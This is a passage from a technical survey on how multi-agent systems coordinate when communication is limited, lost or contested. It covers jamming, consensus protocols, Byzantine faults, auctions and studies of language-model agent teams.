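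Lost messages cause a different problem. If the first agent's good news is lost, the second takes the silence for bad news and both hold, so the team misses a chance but loses nothing. If the reply is lost, the second agent lifts alone and the team loses 5. When each message is lost with probability p, the average reward is 2.8(1 − p)² − 1.7p(1 − p), which is 2.1 at a 10% loss rate. At loss rates above about 26%, the agents would do better to ignore the radio and follow their own readings.

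Sending only bad news looks better on both counts, but it makes the agents treat a missing warning as permission to act. The first agent warns the second if its reading is bad, and the second warns the first only if it has heard nothing and its own reading is bad. This takes 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66 messages on average, and with losses the reward is 2.8 − 1.6p, which never falls below 1.2. But if the penalty for lifting alone were 20 points instead of 5, an enemy who jammed every message would make the agents lose 3.6 points a round. Under the good-news rule, they would hold and lose nothing. Where a wrong action can do serious harm, such as when deciding whether to fire a weapon, agents should act only on a message they have received, even if that means more transmissions.

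### An enemy who listens

Under both rules, an eavesdropper can infer what the messages mean from their timing, even if they are encrypted. Under the good-news rule, an eavesdropper who knows the rule and detects one transmission can infer an 80% probability that the state is good. After a reply, the probability rises to 94%, and the eavesdropper also knows that both agents are about to lift. If the agents transmitted every round whatever their readings, the timing would reveal nothing, but they would again send two messages.

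*Optimal Communication and Control Strategies for a Multi-Agent System* (Kartik, Sudhakara and colleagues, 2022) models this conflict as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever the team loses. Each of the team's two agents has a situation that only it can see. Both agents and the adversary can see a shared situation, which the adversary influences. At each step, the agents decide whether to exchange what they know, at a cost. The probability that an exchange fails depends on the shared situation, so the adversary may be able to make failure more likely. The team looks for the plan that does best against the most damaging adversary.

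The model covers messages with no encryption, imperfect encryption and perfect encryption. Even with perfect encryption, the adversary sees whether the agents tried to communicate. Kartik and colleagues point out that a team without an opponent can do its best with fixed rules, whereas agents facing an adversary may gain by choosing at random. For example, an agent that sometimes calls without news and sometimes keeps good news to itself makes its calls harder to interpret, but it also wastes some messages and misses some chances.

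They also prove that the agents can ignore most of their history. With encryption, each agent needs to consider only its present situation, what the two exchanged at their last successful contact, and the information the adversary also has. Without encryption, the agents have no shared secret to plan around, so good plans are easier to compute. The proofs assume that the adversary never knows anything the team doesn't, so they don't cover an enemy with its own scouts.

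### Limits without an enemy

Bandwidth and delay restrict a centre even when no adversary is listening. *Distributed and Decentralized Control and Task Allocation for Flexible Swarms* (Koifman, Barel and Bruckstein, 2024) notes that steering every agent individually requires central computers and real-time, wideband, long-range links. The computers cope poorly with larger groups, and their failure can halt the whole system.

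If twenty drones each send video at 2 megabits per second, the centre's link has to carry 40 megabits per second. If each drone instead sends a 100-byte position report every second, the total falls by a factor of 2,500, to 16 kilobits per second. The centre can still do much of its coordination with these reports, but it loses much of its ability to judge what the drones are doing, because the operator sees only dots on a map and can't tell what a drone is about to hit.

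A crowded channel also causes delay. If 100 robots take turns to transmit and each turn lasts 50 milliseconds, each robot reports once every five seconds. A robot moving at two metres per second may be ten metres from its last reported position by the time it reports again, and the centre's reply must also wait for a turn. In the model from *Agent swarms*, the accuracy of an initially perfect belief falls to m + (1 − m)e^(−γt) after a time t without news. With m = 0.05 and a decay rate γ of 0.1 per second, accuracy is 0.63 after five seconds and 0.40 after ten.

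Faster equipment can shorten some delays, but distance sets a minimum. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a controller on Earth can choose a rover's destination for the day but can't react in time to stop it from hitting a rock.

Whether to wait for contact depends on how quickly the chance to act disappears. If a share x of the beam agents' opportunities vanishes while they exchange readings, they earn 2.8(1 − x). Acting at once earns them 1.2, so waiting is better unless over 57% of the opportunities vanish. A group choosing which building to search usually has time to communicate first, but two drones about to collide have to act immediately.

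### Orders without replies

One broadcast can instruct any number of agents, and agents that never answer don't reveal themselves by transmitting. Ge and Chen propose such a system, in which a command centre tracks enemy radars and missiles, estimates where its own agents are, assigns them targets, and broadcasts all of this at set intervals. Each agent then plans its own path, considering the distance to its target, the risk from radar and missiles, possible collisions, and how far it can still travel. In simulations, the agents reached moving targets while avoiding enemy radar and one another.

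The centre can still redirect or recall the group, but it no longer receives reports. How much visibility it loses depends on what it can see for itself. Ge and Chen describe a command aircraft that follows its drones by radar, and small fish-like submarines whose positions the centre can't know. If one of these submarines sinks, the centre may keep assigning it targets. If one misses a recall order, the centre can't find out until the submarine fails to return. By Reid and colleagues' definition, such a centre lacks oversight, since it can only attempt to intervene.

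The centre's transmitter also remains exposed, although it can be far from the agents or better protected. Ge and Chen expect the system to be hard to jam, but an enemy close to the agents could drown out the broadcast at their receivers, and the centre wouldn't know.

Koifman and colleagues ask even less of the agents, which have no memory and can't send messages. The agents follow simple rules about distance that keep the group connected. An outside observer who can see the swarm broadcasts a direction, and each agent picks it up with some probability. The agents that receive it move that way, and the others follow because they stay near their neighbours, so the order doesn't have to reach every agent. But the agents are identical and anonymous, so the observer can steer the swarm as a whole but can't single out a faulty member and stop it.

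### When less contact works better

Some groups do better with limited contact even when messages carry no penalty. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied swarms of simple robots that had to agree on the best of several sites. Drones watching a forest fire might similarly have to agree on where firefighters are needed most.

Each robot remembers one site and its own estimate of that site's quality. It broadcasts the site's location, more often if the quality is high. At intervals, it randomly picks one of the messages it has received. If that message names a different site, the robot gives up its opinion and listens until another message recruits it. It then travels to the site it has heard about and makes its own estimate before recruiting others.

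In the simulations, a swarm had fully agreed on a site of quality 0.7 when a site of quality 0.8 appeared. When all the robots could hear one another, swarms of more than ten never switched to the better site. Swarms switched slowly when the communication range was very short, and fastest when it was intermediate. Less communication also helped in experiments with 50 Kilobots, real robots about three centimetres across. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* reports that the robots adapted much more quickly when they could hear only those within ten centimetres.

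When one robot in a group of 50 discovers a better site and can hear all 49 others, nearly every message it receives names the old site, so it soon abandons the new one. With a shorter communication range, it receives fewer of these messages and has more time to recruit a neighbour. *The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing in Collective Monitoring* (Aust, Talamali and colleagues, 2022) attributes the effect to the delay before a newly recruited robot can recruit others, during which supporters of the old site keep broadcasting. The same effect appeared in 50 simulated robots that had to judge whether a floor had more blue or yellow tiles. In some conditions, the robots also adapted faster when they sampled the floor less often.

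The benefit of sharing less depends on a changing environment. According to the review *Balancing Collective Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Agent and Multi-Robot Systems*, sharing as much as possible helps a swarm when conditions stay the same. *Information Exchange Design Patterns for Robot Swarm Foraging* describes a similar trade-off, in which a longer communication range spreads information faster but can also lead to more misinformation and unnecessary travel for recruited robots.

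These findings are compatible with Pynadath and Tambe's proof that free messages never hurt a team. The agents in the proof can remember every message and use it optimally, while Talamali and colleagues' robots have to react to whichever message they happen to pick. A robot with more memory could give one fresh report of a better site more weight than fifty repetitions of an old report.

An operator who tried to correct such a swarm by telling one robot about a better site would probably meet the same resistance as a robot that discovers one. Broadcasting the correction to the whole swarm should work better, but only if the robots are programmed to trust the operator over their neighbours.

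## How agents coordinate when the centre is out of reach

When a swarm can't receive messages from its operator, its agents have to agree on plans by messaging one another, and some of those messages may never arrive. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that one kind of agreement is impossible when messages can be lost.

### The two generals

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes the standard example, which comes from the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley, with the enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

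General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so A can't safely attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement got through. If it didn't, A will stay in camp, so B can't safely attack either. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

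No number of messages solves the problem. Suppose some plan did work, and the generals attacked after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone under this plan, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and by the same argument so is the one before it, and so on until none are left. But the generals can't attack without any messages, because they had not agreed to attack beforehand.

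Halpern and Moses explain the failure through levels of knowledge. Each delivered message adds at most one level. After the first, B knows the plan; after the second, A knows that B knows it; after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows it. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which includes every level, so no finite number of deliveries is enough. More generally, if any message may fail to arrive, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them.

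For a fact to be common knowledge, everyone must know it and also know that the others know it, as another of their examples shows. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. At first both say no. Alice then realises that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and the second time both say yes. If the father had told each child in private, neither could have worked this out, because neither would have known that the other had heard it. A centre that briefs its agents before they set out should therefore brief them together, so that each knows what the others have heard.

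Reliable delivery isn't quite enough either. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) describe a channel on which every message arrives, but after a delay that can vary slightly. Even if the delay is never more than a nanosecond, the message does not become common knowledge, because neither side can tell exactly when the other's knowledge changes. A shared clock solves this. If a message is stamped 12:00:00 when sent and always arrives within a second, it is common knowledge at 12:00:01. Real clocks never agree perfectly, but most tasks allow for small differences. If it is enough for the generals to attack within a second of each other, A can attack on sending the message and B on receiving it. But if messages can get lost, even this looser agreement isn't certain.

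### Accepting a small risk or agreeing beforehand

Generals who can tolerate a small risk of attacking alone can do much better, though acknowledgements help them less than one might expect. Suppose each messenger independently has a 10% chance of not arriving, and B attacks on receiving A's message. If A sends the message and attacks regardless, A has a 10% chance of attacking alone. If A instead waits for B's acknowledgement, B has a 10% chance of attacking alone after sending it. Whoever sends the last message bears the same risk, however many messages came before.

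Sending several copies of the last message reduces the risk. If A sends three messengers with the same order and then attacks, the chance of attacking alone falls to 0.1%, and with six to one in a million. If a joint attack earns 10 points and a lone attack loses 1,000, the average result is −91 with one messenger and about 9 with three. But this assumes that the messengers fail independently. An enemy who holds the only bridge can catch all six, and a jammer can block every copy of a radio message, so copies should travel by different routes or on different frequencies.

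Generals who agree on a plan before they separate may not need messages. The impossibility proof assumes that they don't attack if they hear nothing. If they have already agreed to attack at dawn on Tuesday, each can do so without hearing from the other. Halpern and Moses note that facts built into agents before they join a system can be common knowledge, and that if agents share a clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. But the generals can't safely call off the attack, because a cancellation, like an order, may not arrive.

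### Conventions

A convention applies the same idea to situations that come up repeatedly. Fagin and colleagues credit the philosopher David Lewis with the point that a convention has to be common knowledge among those who follow it. Drivers go on green because they expect drivers on the other road to stop on red.

Two robots that meet in a narrow tunnel can follow the rule that the one with the lower serial number backs up. Each robot has to see the other and recognise its number, but they don't have to exchange messages. The rule has to depend on something that differs between the robots, because two copies of the same program with the same view of the tunnel might both back up, then both drive forward, and keep repeating this.

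*Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists, among rule-based methods, the lexicographic convention, which ranks the agents and their possible actions in a fixed order. Suppose two robots have to search an east room and a west room, and it doesn't matter which robot takes which. Both start with Robot 1 and assign it the room that comes first alphabetically, so each can work out for itself that Robot 1 goes east and Robot 2 goes west.

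Conventions can also help two robots find each other after they lose contact. If one always waits at the last junction where they had contact while the other searches, they will eventually meet, as long as the searcher can reach every junction. If both wait, they will never meet, and if both search, they may keep missing each other.

A convention guarantees matching actions only if all the agents have the same rule and see the same trigger. It can fail if half the group has missed a software update, or if one robot misreads a serial number. The agents also can't adapt the rule to something only one of them has discovered. If Robot 1 finds the east room flooded, Robot 2 will still leave that room to Robot 1.

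### Reading actions and traces

An agent can learn about another's situation without exchanging messages if it can see the other's actions and knows what usually prompts them. For example, when a car brakes hard, the drivers behind it can infer that there is something in the road. Such inferences can be wrong, because different situations often lead to the same action.

In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) tried to make an agent's actions more informative. A simulated aircraft had to stay close to a point on the ground, while an observer estimated its position and velocity from its steering commands. An aircraft that flies a perfect circle keeps the same bank angle all the way round, so the observer can work out the circle but not where on it the aircraft is. They therefore trained a second policy, which earned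 rewards for the observer's accuracy as well as for staying near the point.

The test comprised 14,500 flights with each policy. Under the ordinary policy, the observer's estimate went completely astray in nearly a third of the flights. Even without those flights, the median position error at the end was 3.85 metres, compared with 1.29 metres under the new policy. The new policy only slightly reduced the aircraft's reward for staying near the point, which was 79.1 at the 80th percentile, compared with 80.1 under the ordinary policy. In an example flight, the aircraft still flew roughly in a circle, but centred slightly east of the point. The observer needed about 50 seconds of commands, or two circuits, to recover the aircraft's full position and velocity.

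The observer had advantages a real one might lack. It knew the aircraft's policy and flight dynamics, received the steering commands directly, and started with a rough estimate of the aircraft's position. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird tested only one aircraft at a time, so they haven't shown that a team can coordinate this way. If the method works outside simulation, it could help an overseer who can see an agent but has no radio contact with it, but it could equally help an enemy who has obtained the policy.

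Agents can also leave information behind for others to find. Sun and colleagues describe this as indirect communication through changes to the environment, or stigmergy. Ants do this with scent trails, and a robot could leave a marker at the entrance to a tunnel it has searched, recording the time and the result. Robots that pass later need to find and understand the marker, but they don't need contact with the robot that left it.

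Markers reduce repeated work but don't eliminate it. Two robots that enter a tunnel from opposite ends may each find no marker and start searching. Markers also go out of date, for example if the roof falls in after a robot has marked the tunnel as safe. An enemy can read, remove or forge them.

### Watching the opponent

Falco argues in *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy* (2026) that an opponent can unwillingly pass information between agents that can't talk to each other. In one example, two pursuers each know which side of an evader they are on, but not where the other pursuer is. They want to close in only if the evader is between them. The evader can see both pursuers. It flees under pressure if they are on the same side, but has no escape route if they are on opposite sides. The pursuers can therefore agree in advance to close in only when they see that the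 evader isn't moving.

The evader can try to fool the pursuers by moving stealthily, but this makes escape harder. In the version that Falco solves, the pursuers score 0.469 on average. They would score 0.25 if they ignored the evader's reaction, and 0.5 if they could talk to each other.

The method works only if the opponent sees the relevant fact about the group and every member can see the opponent's reaction. The members must also fix their rules in advance, and the opponent must know these rules, because the rules affect whether it has a reason to mislead the group.

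In another of Falco's examples, an observer sees a coin toss and reports the result to three people, who have to guess it. The observer earns 6 points for telling the truth and loses 5 for each person who guesses correctly. If one person always follows the report and the others ignore it, the observer gains 6 points and loses 5 by telling the truth, so it does better to be honest. If two people follow the report, honesty still earns 6 points but loses 10, so the observer does better to lie. The group gets honest reports only if most of its members promise not to use them. An opponent that cares enough about its own goals has no reason to lie even when the whole group reacts fully to its reports, and the group can then do as well as if it knew everything.

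Falco's October preprint is theoretical. Nobody has yet run the coin experiment with people, and Falco notes that the intended applications have not been tested empirically. The proofs also need independent checking, because an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, derived and wrote them under Falco's direction. Members could learn nothing reliable from an opponent that doesn't notice the group or behaves erratically.

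### Shared boards

Agents that have lost contact with the centre may still reach a shared folder, database or task list. A shared store like this is more convenient than scattered markers because agents know where to look. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors share a memory and base all their knowledge on it, anything one of them knows is common knowledge.

Language-model agents usually fall short of this, because the board may have changed since an agent last read it. Two agents may both read that a task is open and start it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents working at the same time may act on old information or overwrite each other's progress.

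A board can prevent duplicate claims by checking that a task is open and marking it as claimed in a single step. Claims should also expire, or an agent that crashes will block its task for good. But a false entry can mislead every agent that reads it, and if the board fails, the agents can no longer coordinate through it. Keeping copies on several machines protects against a failure, though the copies can diverge if the machines lose contact.

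### Auctions

In an auction, agents divide up tasks by comparing how well each could do them. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduces the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which doesn't need an auctioneer.

Each robot keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it. It builds a bundle of tasks one at a time, each time adding the task worth most to it given those it already has, as long as its bid beats the highest one on its list. Then it exchanges lists with its neighbours. If another robot has outbid it for a task, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it had calculated those bids expecting to do the lost task too. It then bids again, and the auction ends when the lists stop changing.

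Suppose two robots have to guard a door, some stairs and a roof. The table gives the value of each task to a robot with no other tasks. A robot subtracts 3 points from its next bid for each task already in its bundle, because its battery has to last longer.

| | Door | Stairs | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Robot 2 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Robot 1 first bids 10 for the stairs. The door is now worth 9 − 3 = 6 to it and the roof 5 − 3 = 2, so it adds the door with a bid of 6. The roof would then be worth 5 − 6 = −1, so Robot 1 stops bidding. Robot 2 bids 12 for the stairs and 7 − 3 = 4 for the roof. The door would then be worth 4 − 6 = −2, so Robot 2 also stops.

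When the robots exchange lists, Robot 1 learns that it has lost the stairs by 10 to 12. It gives up the stairs and the door, because its bid of 6 for the door assumed it would be guarding the stairs too. It now has no tasks, so it bids the full 9 for the door. The roof would be worth 2 to it, which doesn't beat Robot 2's bid of 4. After another exchange, both lists show Robot 1 at the door and Robot 2 on the stairs and the roof. The total is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25, which is the best possible in this case.

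Choi and colleagues prove that the robots always reach an assignment without conflicts if their network stays connected and no task becomes more valuable to a robot because of the other tasks it already has. If the robots' information is accurate, the assignment's total value is at least half of the best possible. Each robot only needs to know what each task is worth to itself and to exchange lists with its neighbours.

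If contact fails before the first exchange, both robots will go to the stairs. If it fails after they have agreed and Robot 2 then breaks down, nobody will guard the stairs or the roof, and Robot 1 won't know. Ponda, Huber and colleagues (2011), in *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning*, extended the algorithm to deal with the risk of such outages. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2013), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, adapted it for robots that exchange messages at different times.

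The basic auction also gives each task to a single robot, which wouldn't work for lifting a beam that needs two robots. *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints* adds a procedure that removes tasks when the robots can't meet the requirements for working together.

### Elected leaders and majorities

Agents can also choose a temporary leader to assign the tasks. The simplest rule is that each agent follows the lowest-numbered agent it can hear. The agents have to send regular signals so that the rest notice if the leader disappears. But if the group splits in two, each part will choose its own leader, and the two leaders may give conflicting orders.

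Protocols such as Raft, which many databases use, avoid this by holding votes. Elections have numbered terms, each agent votes only once per term, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of the whole group, so two candidates can't both win the same term. An old leader that has lost contact may not know that the others have replaced it, so every leader also needs a majority to confirm each decision before it takes effect. A leader elected this way can take over only the coordination authority that the centre has delegated to the group.

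Suppose five drones share one landing pad, and they split into a group of three and a group of two that can't contact each other. The three can decide who lands next because they are a majority of the five. The two have to wait, even if they agree with each other. This rule prevents conflicting decisions because any two groups of three from the five share at least one member, and that member won't confirm both decisions. If each group needed only a majority of the drones it could reach, the three might give the pad to one drone and the two to another, and the drones could collide.

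The two drones can't tell whether the other three have crashed or are only out of range, so they can't safely lower the number of votes they need. They can continue their current tasks or follow a rule set before the split, such as flying to a reserve pad after ten minutes. Without such a rule, they would wait indefinitely if the other three had crashed. If the five split into groups of two, two and one, no group can decide anything. An even number of agents makes a deadlock more likely, since four can split into two pairs.

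The choice between waiting and risking a conflict is an example of the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002. A system is consistent if all its members behave as though they read a single up-to-date record, and available if every working member that receives a request answers it. Under the theorem, a system can't guarantee both when its network may split. If a drone on one side of a split takes the pad, a drone on the other side can't learn about it. When asked whether the pad is free, the second drone must either give an answer that may be wrong or wait until contact returns.

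Designers can choose separately for each kind of decision whether agents that lose contact should carry on or wait. Robots mapping a tunnel can keep adding to their own copies of the map and merge them later. Waiting is safer when conflicting decisions would do lasting harm, for example if both sides of a split group could use its only explosive charge or spend the same money.

### Agents that send false messages

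Majority voting protects a group from agents that stop working, but only if the rest follow the rules. A broken or captured agent may send different messages to different members, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault.

Three agents can't cope with even one such fault. Suppose the commander orders A to attack, but B reports that it was ordered to retreat. A can't tell whether the commander or B is lying. If A always obeys the commander, a faulty commander can send A to attack and B to retreat. If A goes by B's report instead, a faulty B can make A disobey an honest commander.

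A fourth agent solves the problem. The three agents under the commander tell each other what order they received, and each follows the majority. If one of them lies, each honest agent still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander sends them different orders, all three see the same set of orders and make the same choice.

In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to reach agreement if up to f of them may behave arbitrarily. If faulty agents only stop working, majority voting needs 2f + 1.

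| Faulty agents | Group size if they only stop | Group size if they may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

Fewer agents can be enough if messages always arrive within a known time and the agents sign them so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. The protocol ensures only that the honest agents agree, so if their sensors are wrong, they may all agree on something false.

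### Copies of one model

The bound of 3f + 1 holds however the faults arise, but the designer has to choose f, usually by assuming that agents fail independently. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of being faulty. A group of seven can tolerate two faults, and if faults are independent, the chance of more than two is about 0.4%. With ten agents, which can tolerate three faults, the chance of exceeding the limit falls to about 0.1%.

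Seven copies of one language model may all misread the same instruction or fall for the same malicious text. If each copy has a 5% chance of failing and they always fail together, the chance of more faults than the group can tolerate is also 5%, however many copies the designer adds.

Agents that start with different errors may come to share them. Mieczkowski and colleagues warn that language-model agents can reinforce wrong conclusions by agreeing with one another, and cite research in which the gains from adding agents depend on how different the agents are. Using models from several developers, different sensors and different sources of information should make shared failures less common. But separate developers may train their models on much of the same text, so a designer should give all the agents the same test cases and count how often they fail the same ones before choosing f.

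## Central and distributed control in language-model teams

Researchers can test how much central control language-model agents need by giving the same tasks to teams organised in different ways. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of which had three workers.

### One question, three teams

One of their test sets contains questions for a junior financial analyst. If the question is how a merger will affect a company's earnings, one agent might misread thousands as millions.

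In a team of independent agents, each agent works on the question without seeing the others' work. A program then joins their answers end to end, without comparing them or taking a vote. If one of three agents gets a figure wrong, the wrong figure goes into the final answer even if the other two have the right one.

An orchestrator splits the question among workers. One might search the news, another the company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations. The workers report only to the orchestrator, which can compare their reports, send work back and write the final answer. It may notice that one earnings figure is a thousand times larger than another, but if only one worker has read the filings, the orchestrator has no second figure to compare. It can also make mistakes when it divides the work.

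In a peer network, the agents read and respond to each other's answers over three rounds of debate, then settle on a joint answer. Any agent can catch a wrong figure, but the agents can also persuade each other to accept it.

Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid, in which an orchestrator directs the workers and the workers can message each other. They compared how often different kinds of error occurred:

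| Error | One agent | Independent | Peer network | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Rounding and unit errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The orchestrator kept track of earlier information best, probably because it receives all the reports. It handled numbers no better than the peer network did. Misunderstandings rose to 12.4% in the hybrid, so adding a second way to catch errors also gave the agents more ways to confuse each other.

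### Gains and losses by task

The study covers 260 combinations of model, team and test set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every team had the same tools and instructions. To keep the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues gave each team and each single agent the same total budget for reasoning, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much each team's rate differed from it, as a percentage of the single agent's rate:

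| Task | One agent | Independent | Peer network | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −6.5% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

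The financial questions are easy to divide because agents can study news, filings and operations at the same time. Even the independent agents gained 57%, so most of the benefit came from having more agents look for information. The orchestrator added a smaller gain.

The Minecraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. An orchestrator assigned one worker to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. The team then spent much of its budget on messages.

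On average across the six test sets, the peer network succeeded 47.7% of the time, the single agent 46.6%, the orchestrated team 46.3%, the hybrid 45.2% and the independent agents 37.0%. A designer who knows nothing about the task therefore has little reason to prefer an orchestrator to a peer network, or either of them to a single agent.

The teams also took more turns, with an average of 26.1 for a peer network and 27.7 for an orchestrated team, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. If 4,800 tokens cover all turns, the single agent has about 670 tokens per turn and the orchestrated team about 170. However, Kim and colleagues also report that orchestrated teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the single agent, with almost the same success rate. This is consistent with the matched budget only if the successes were divided by a token count that includes tokens outside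 that budget, such as messages. Some teams may therefore have used much more computing power than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics don't support it that strongly. Their strictest test, which accounts for similarity among results from the same test set, supports the finding that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. It doesn't support the claim that the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves (p = 0.105). Some results in the table also don't fit the 45% threshold. The peer network improved on a single agent that already succeeded at 62.9% of office tasks, while the orchestrator made results worse on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

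Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it. But for each of three newer models on the web research task, it predicted that the hybrid would do best, and the hybrid never did. The command-line and software results are also imprecise, because they tested each combination on only 20 tasks.

An orchestrator doesn't have to be the strongest model in the team. In web research, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. This held for models from all three companies. The differences are small, but they suggest that a designer with only a few strong agents should not automatically put one in charge.

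### What 17.2 means

Later papers have quoted this study's figures that errors grow 17.2-fold with independent agents and 4.4-fold with an orchestrator. A single agent already fails 53.4% of the time, so the first figure can't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent.

The current version of the study separates two measures. One of them, task-level amplification, is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates above give 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for an orchestrated team and 0.98 for a peer network.

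The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, an estimate from the agents' logs of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Amplification is 7.8 for a peer network and 5.1 for the hybrid. This definition doesn't fit independent agents well, since they don't coordinate and the error counts include no misunderstandings between them. Elsewhere in the study, Kim and colleagues attribute the 17.2 to individual mistakes that reach the final answer unchecked.

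The study also has only one trace-level figure for each kind of team and applies it to every task, so the figure can't show whether an orchestrator contains errors better in finance than in programming. In the statistical model, the figure did not predict success by itself or in combination with the number of tools, but it did in combination with the single agent's success rate. The task-level figures are a better guide to how many more wrong answers to expect.

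### Fifteen settings between central and distributed

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, looked for a balance between central and distributed control. They used five agents, all running on Qwen3-Next-80B, and an adjustable parameter, d, with fifteen settings from 0 to 1.

At d = 0, an orchestrator gets the whole task, plans the work, picks workers and reviews their results. At d = 1, a peer network gets the whole task, and the agent holding it can do it, split it or pass it on. At the thirteen settings in between, a coordinator program first breaks the task into pieces and sends each one at random to the orchestrator or the peers. Up to d = 0.5, the pieces are small and each has a 2d chance of going to the peers. Above 0.5, the pieces are larger and the chance is 2d − 1. The peers therefore get every piece at d = 0.5, but the orchestrator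 gets nearly all of them at d = 0.5001.

Peng and colleagues ran every setting three times on most of the test sets. The agents had practised beforehand on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. For MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, Peng and colleagues also tested agents that had practised on similar exam questions, and ran those twice. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets:

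| Test set | d = 0 | Best setting in between | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7 (20.0–23.0) | 88.7 (87.0–91.0), d = 0.9999 | 95.3 (95.0–96.0) |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 61.9 (60.0–65.6) | 66.7 (65.6–67.8), d = 0.6 | 48.1 (45.5–52.2) |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.2 (65.5–66.6) | 85.6 (85.2–86.3), d = 0.5 | 84.1 (82.1–85.7) |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on it | 70.5 (70.2–70.8) | 84.8 (83.9–85.7), d = 0.25 | 64.3 (46.4–82.2) |
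| RBench-T, graduate-level questions | 55.8 (50.6–58.4) | 73.0 (68.4–78.0), d = 0.5001 | 55.4 (54.8–56.0) |
| SMFR, problems about two investors | 24.3 (22.9–25.0) | 41.1 (37.5–44.7), d = 0.0001 | 4.2 (3.2–5.2) |

Thirteen of the fifteen settings were between the two extremes. If all fifteen were equally good, one of these thirteen would come first by chance in 13/15 of the rows, or about 5.2 of the six. One came first in five rows, so the result is no evidence that intermediate settings are better.

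The size of the lead is more informative. On MMLU-Pro without practice, the best middle setting led by 1.5 points, and its scores overlapped with those at d = 1. On AIME it led by 4.8 points, though its worst run only tied the best run at d = 0. The leads of 14 to 17 points in the last three rows are hard to explain by luck.

However, most of that lead seems to come from breaking up the task. At d = 0.0001, the orchestrator still gets practically every piece, yet accuracy on BBH rises from 21.7% at d = 0 to 75.0%, and it also rises in four other rows. Peng and colleagues caution that their results don't show that mixing the two kinds of control causes the gains. An accuracy of 21.7% is so low that the orchestrator at d = 0 may have been a poor one.

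A fairer test keeps the pieces the same size and changes only who handles them, which is possible with their figures for d = 0.0001 to 0.5:

| Test set | All pieces to the orchestrator | Best of four mixtures | All pieces to the peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 75.0 | 81.5 | 88.3 |
| AIME | 60.0 | 61.1 | 58.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on it | 83.9 | 84.8 | 83.9 |
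| RBench-T | 63.3 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| SMFR | 41.1 | 39.9 | 34.4 |

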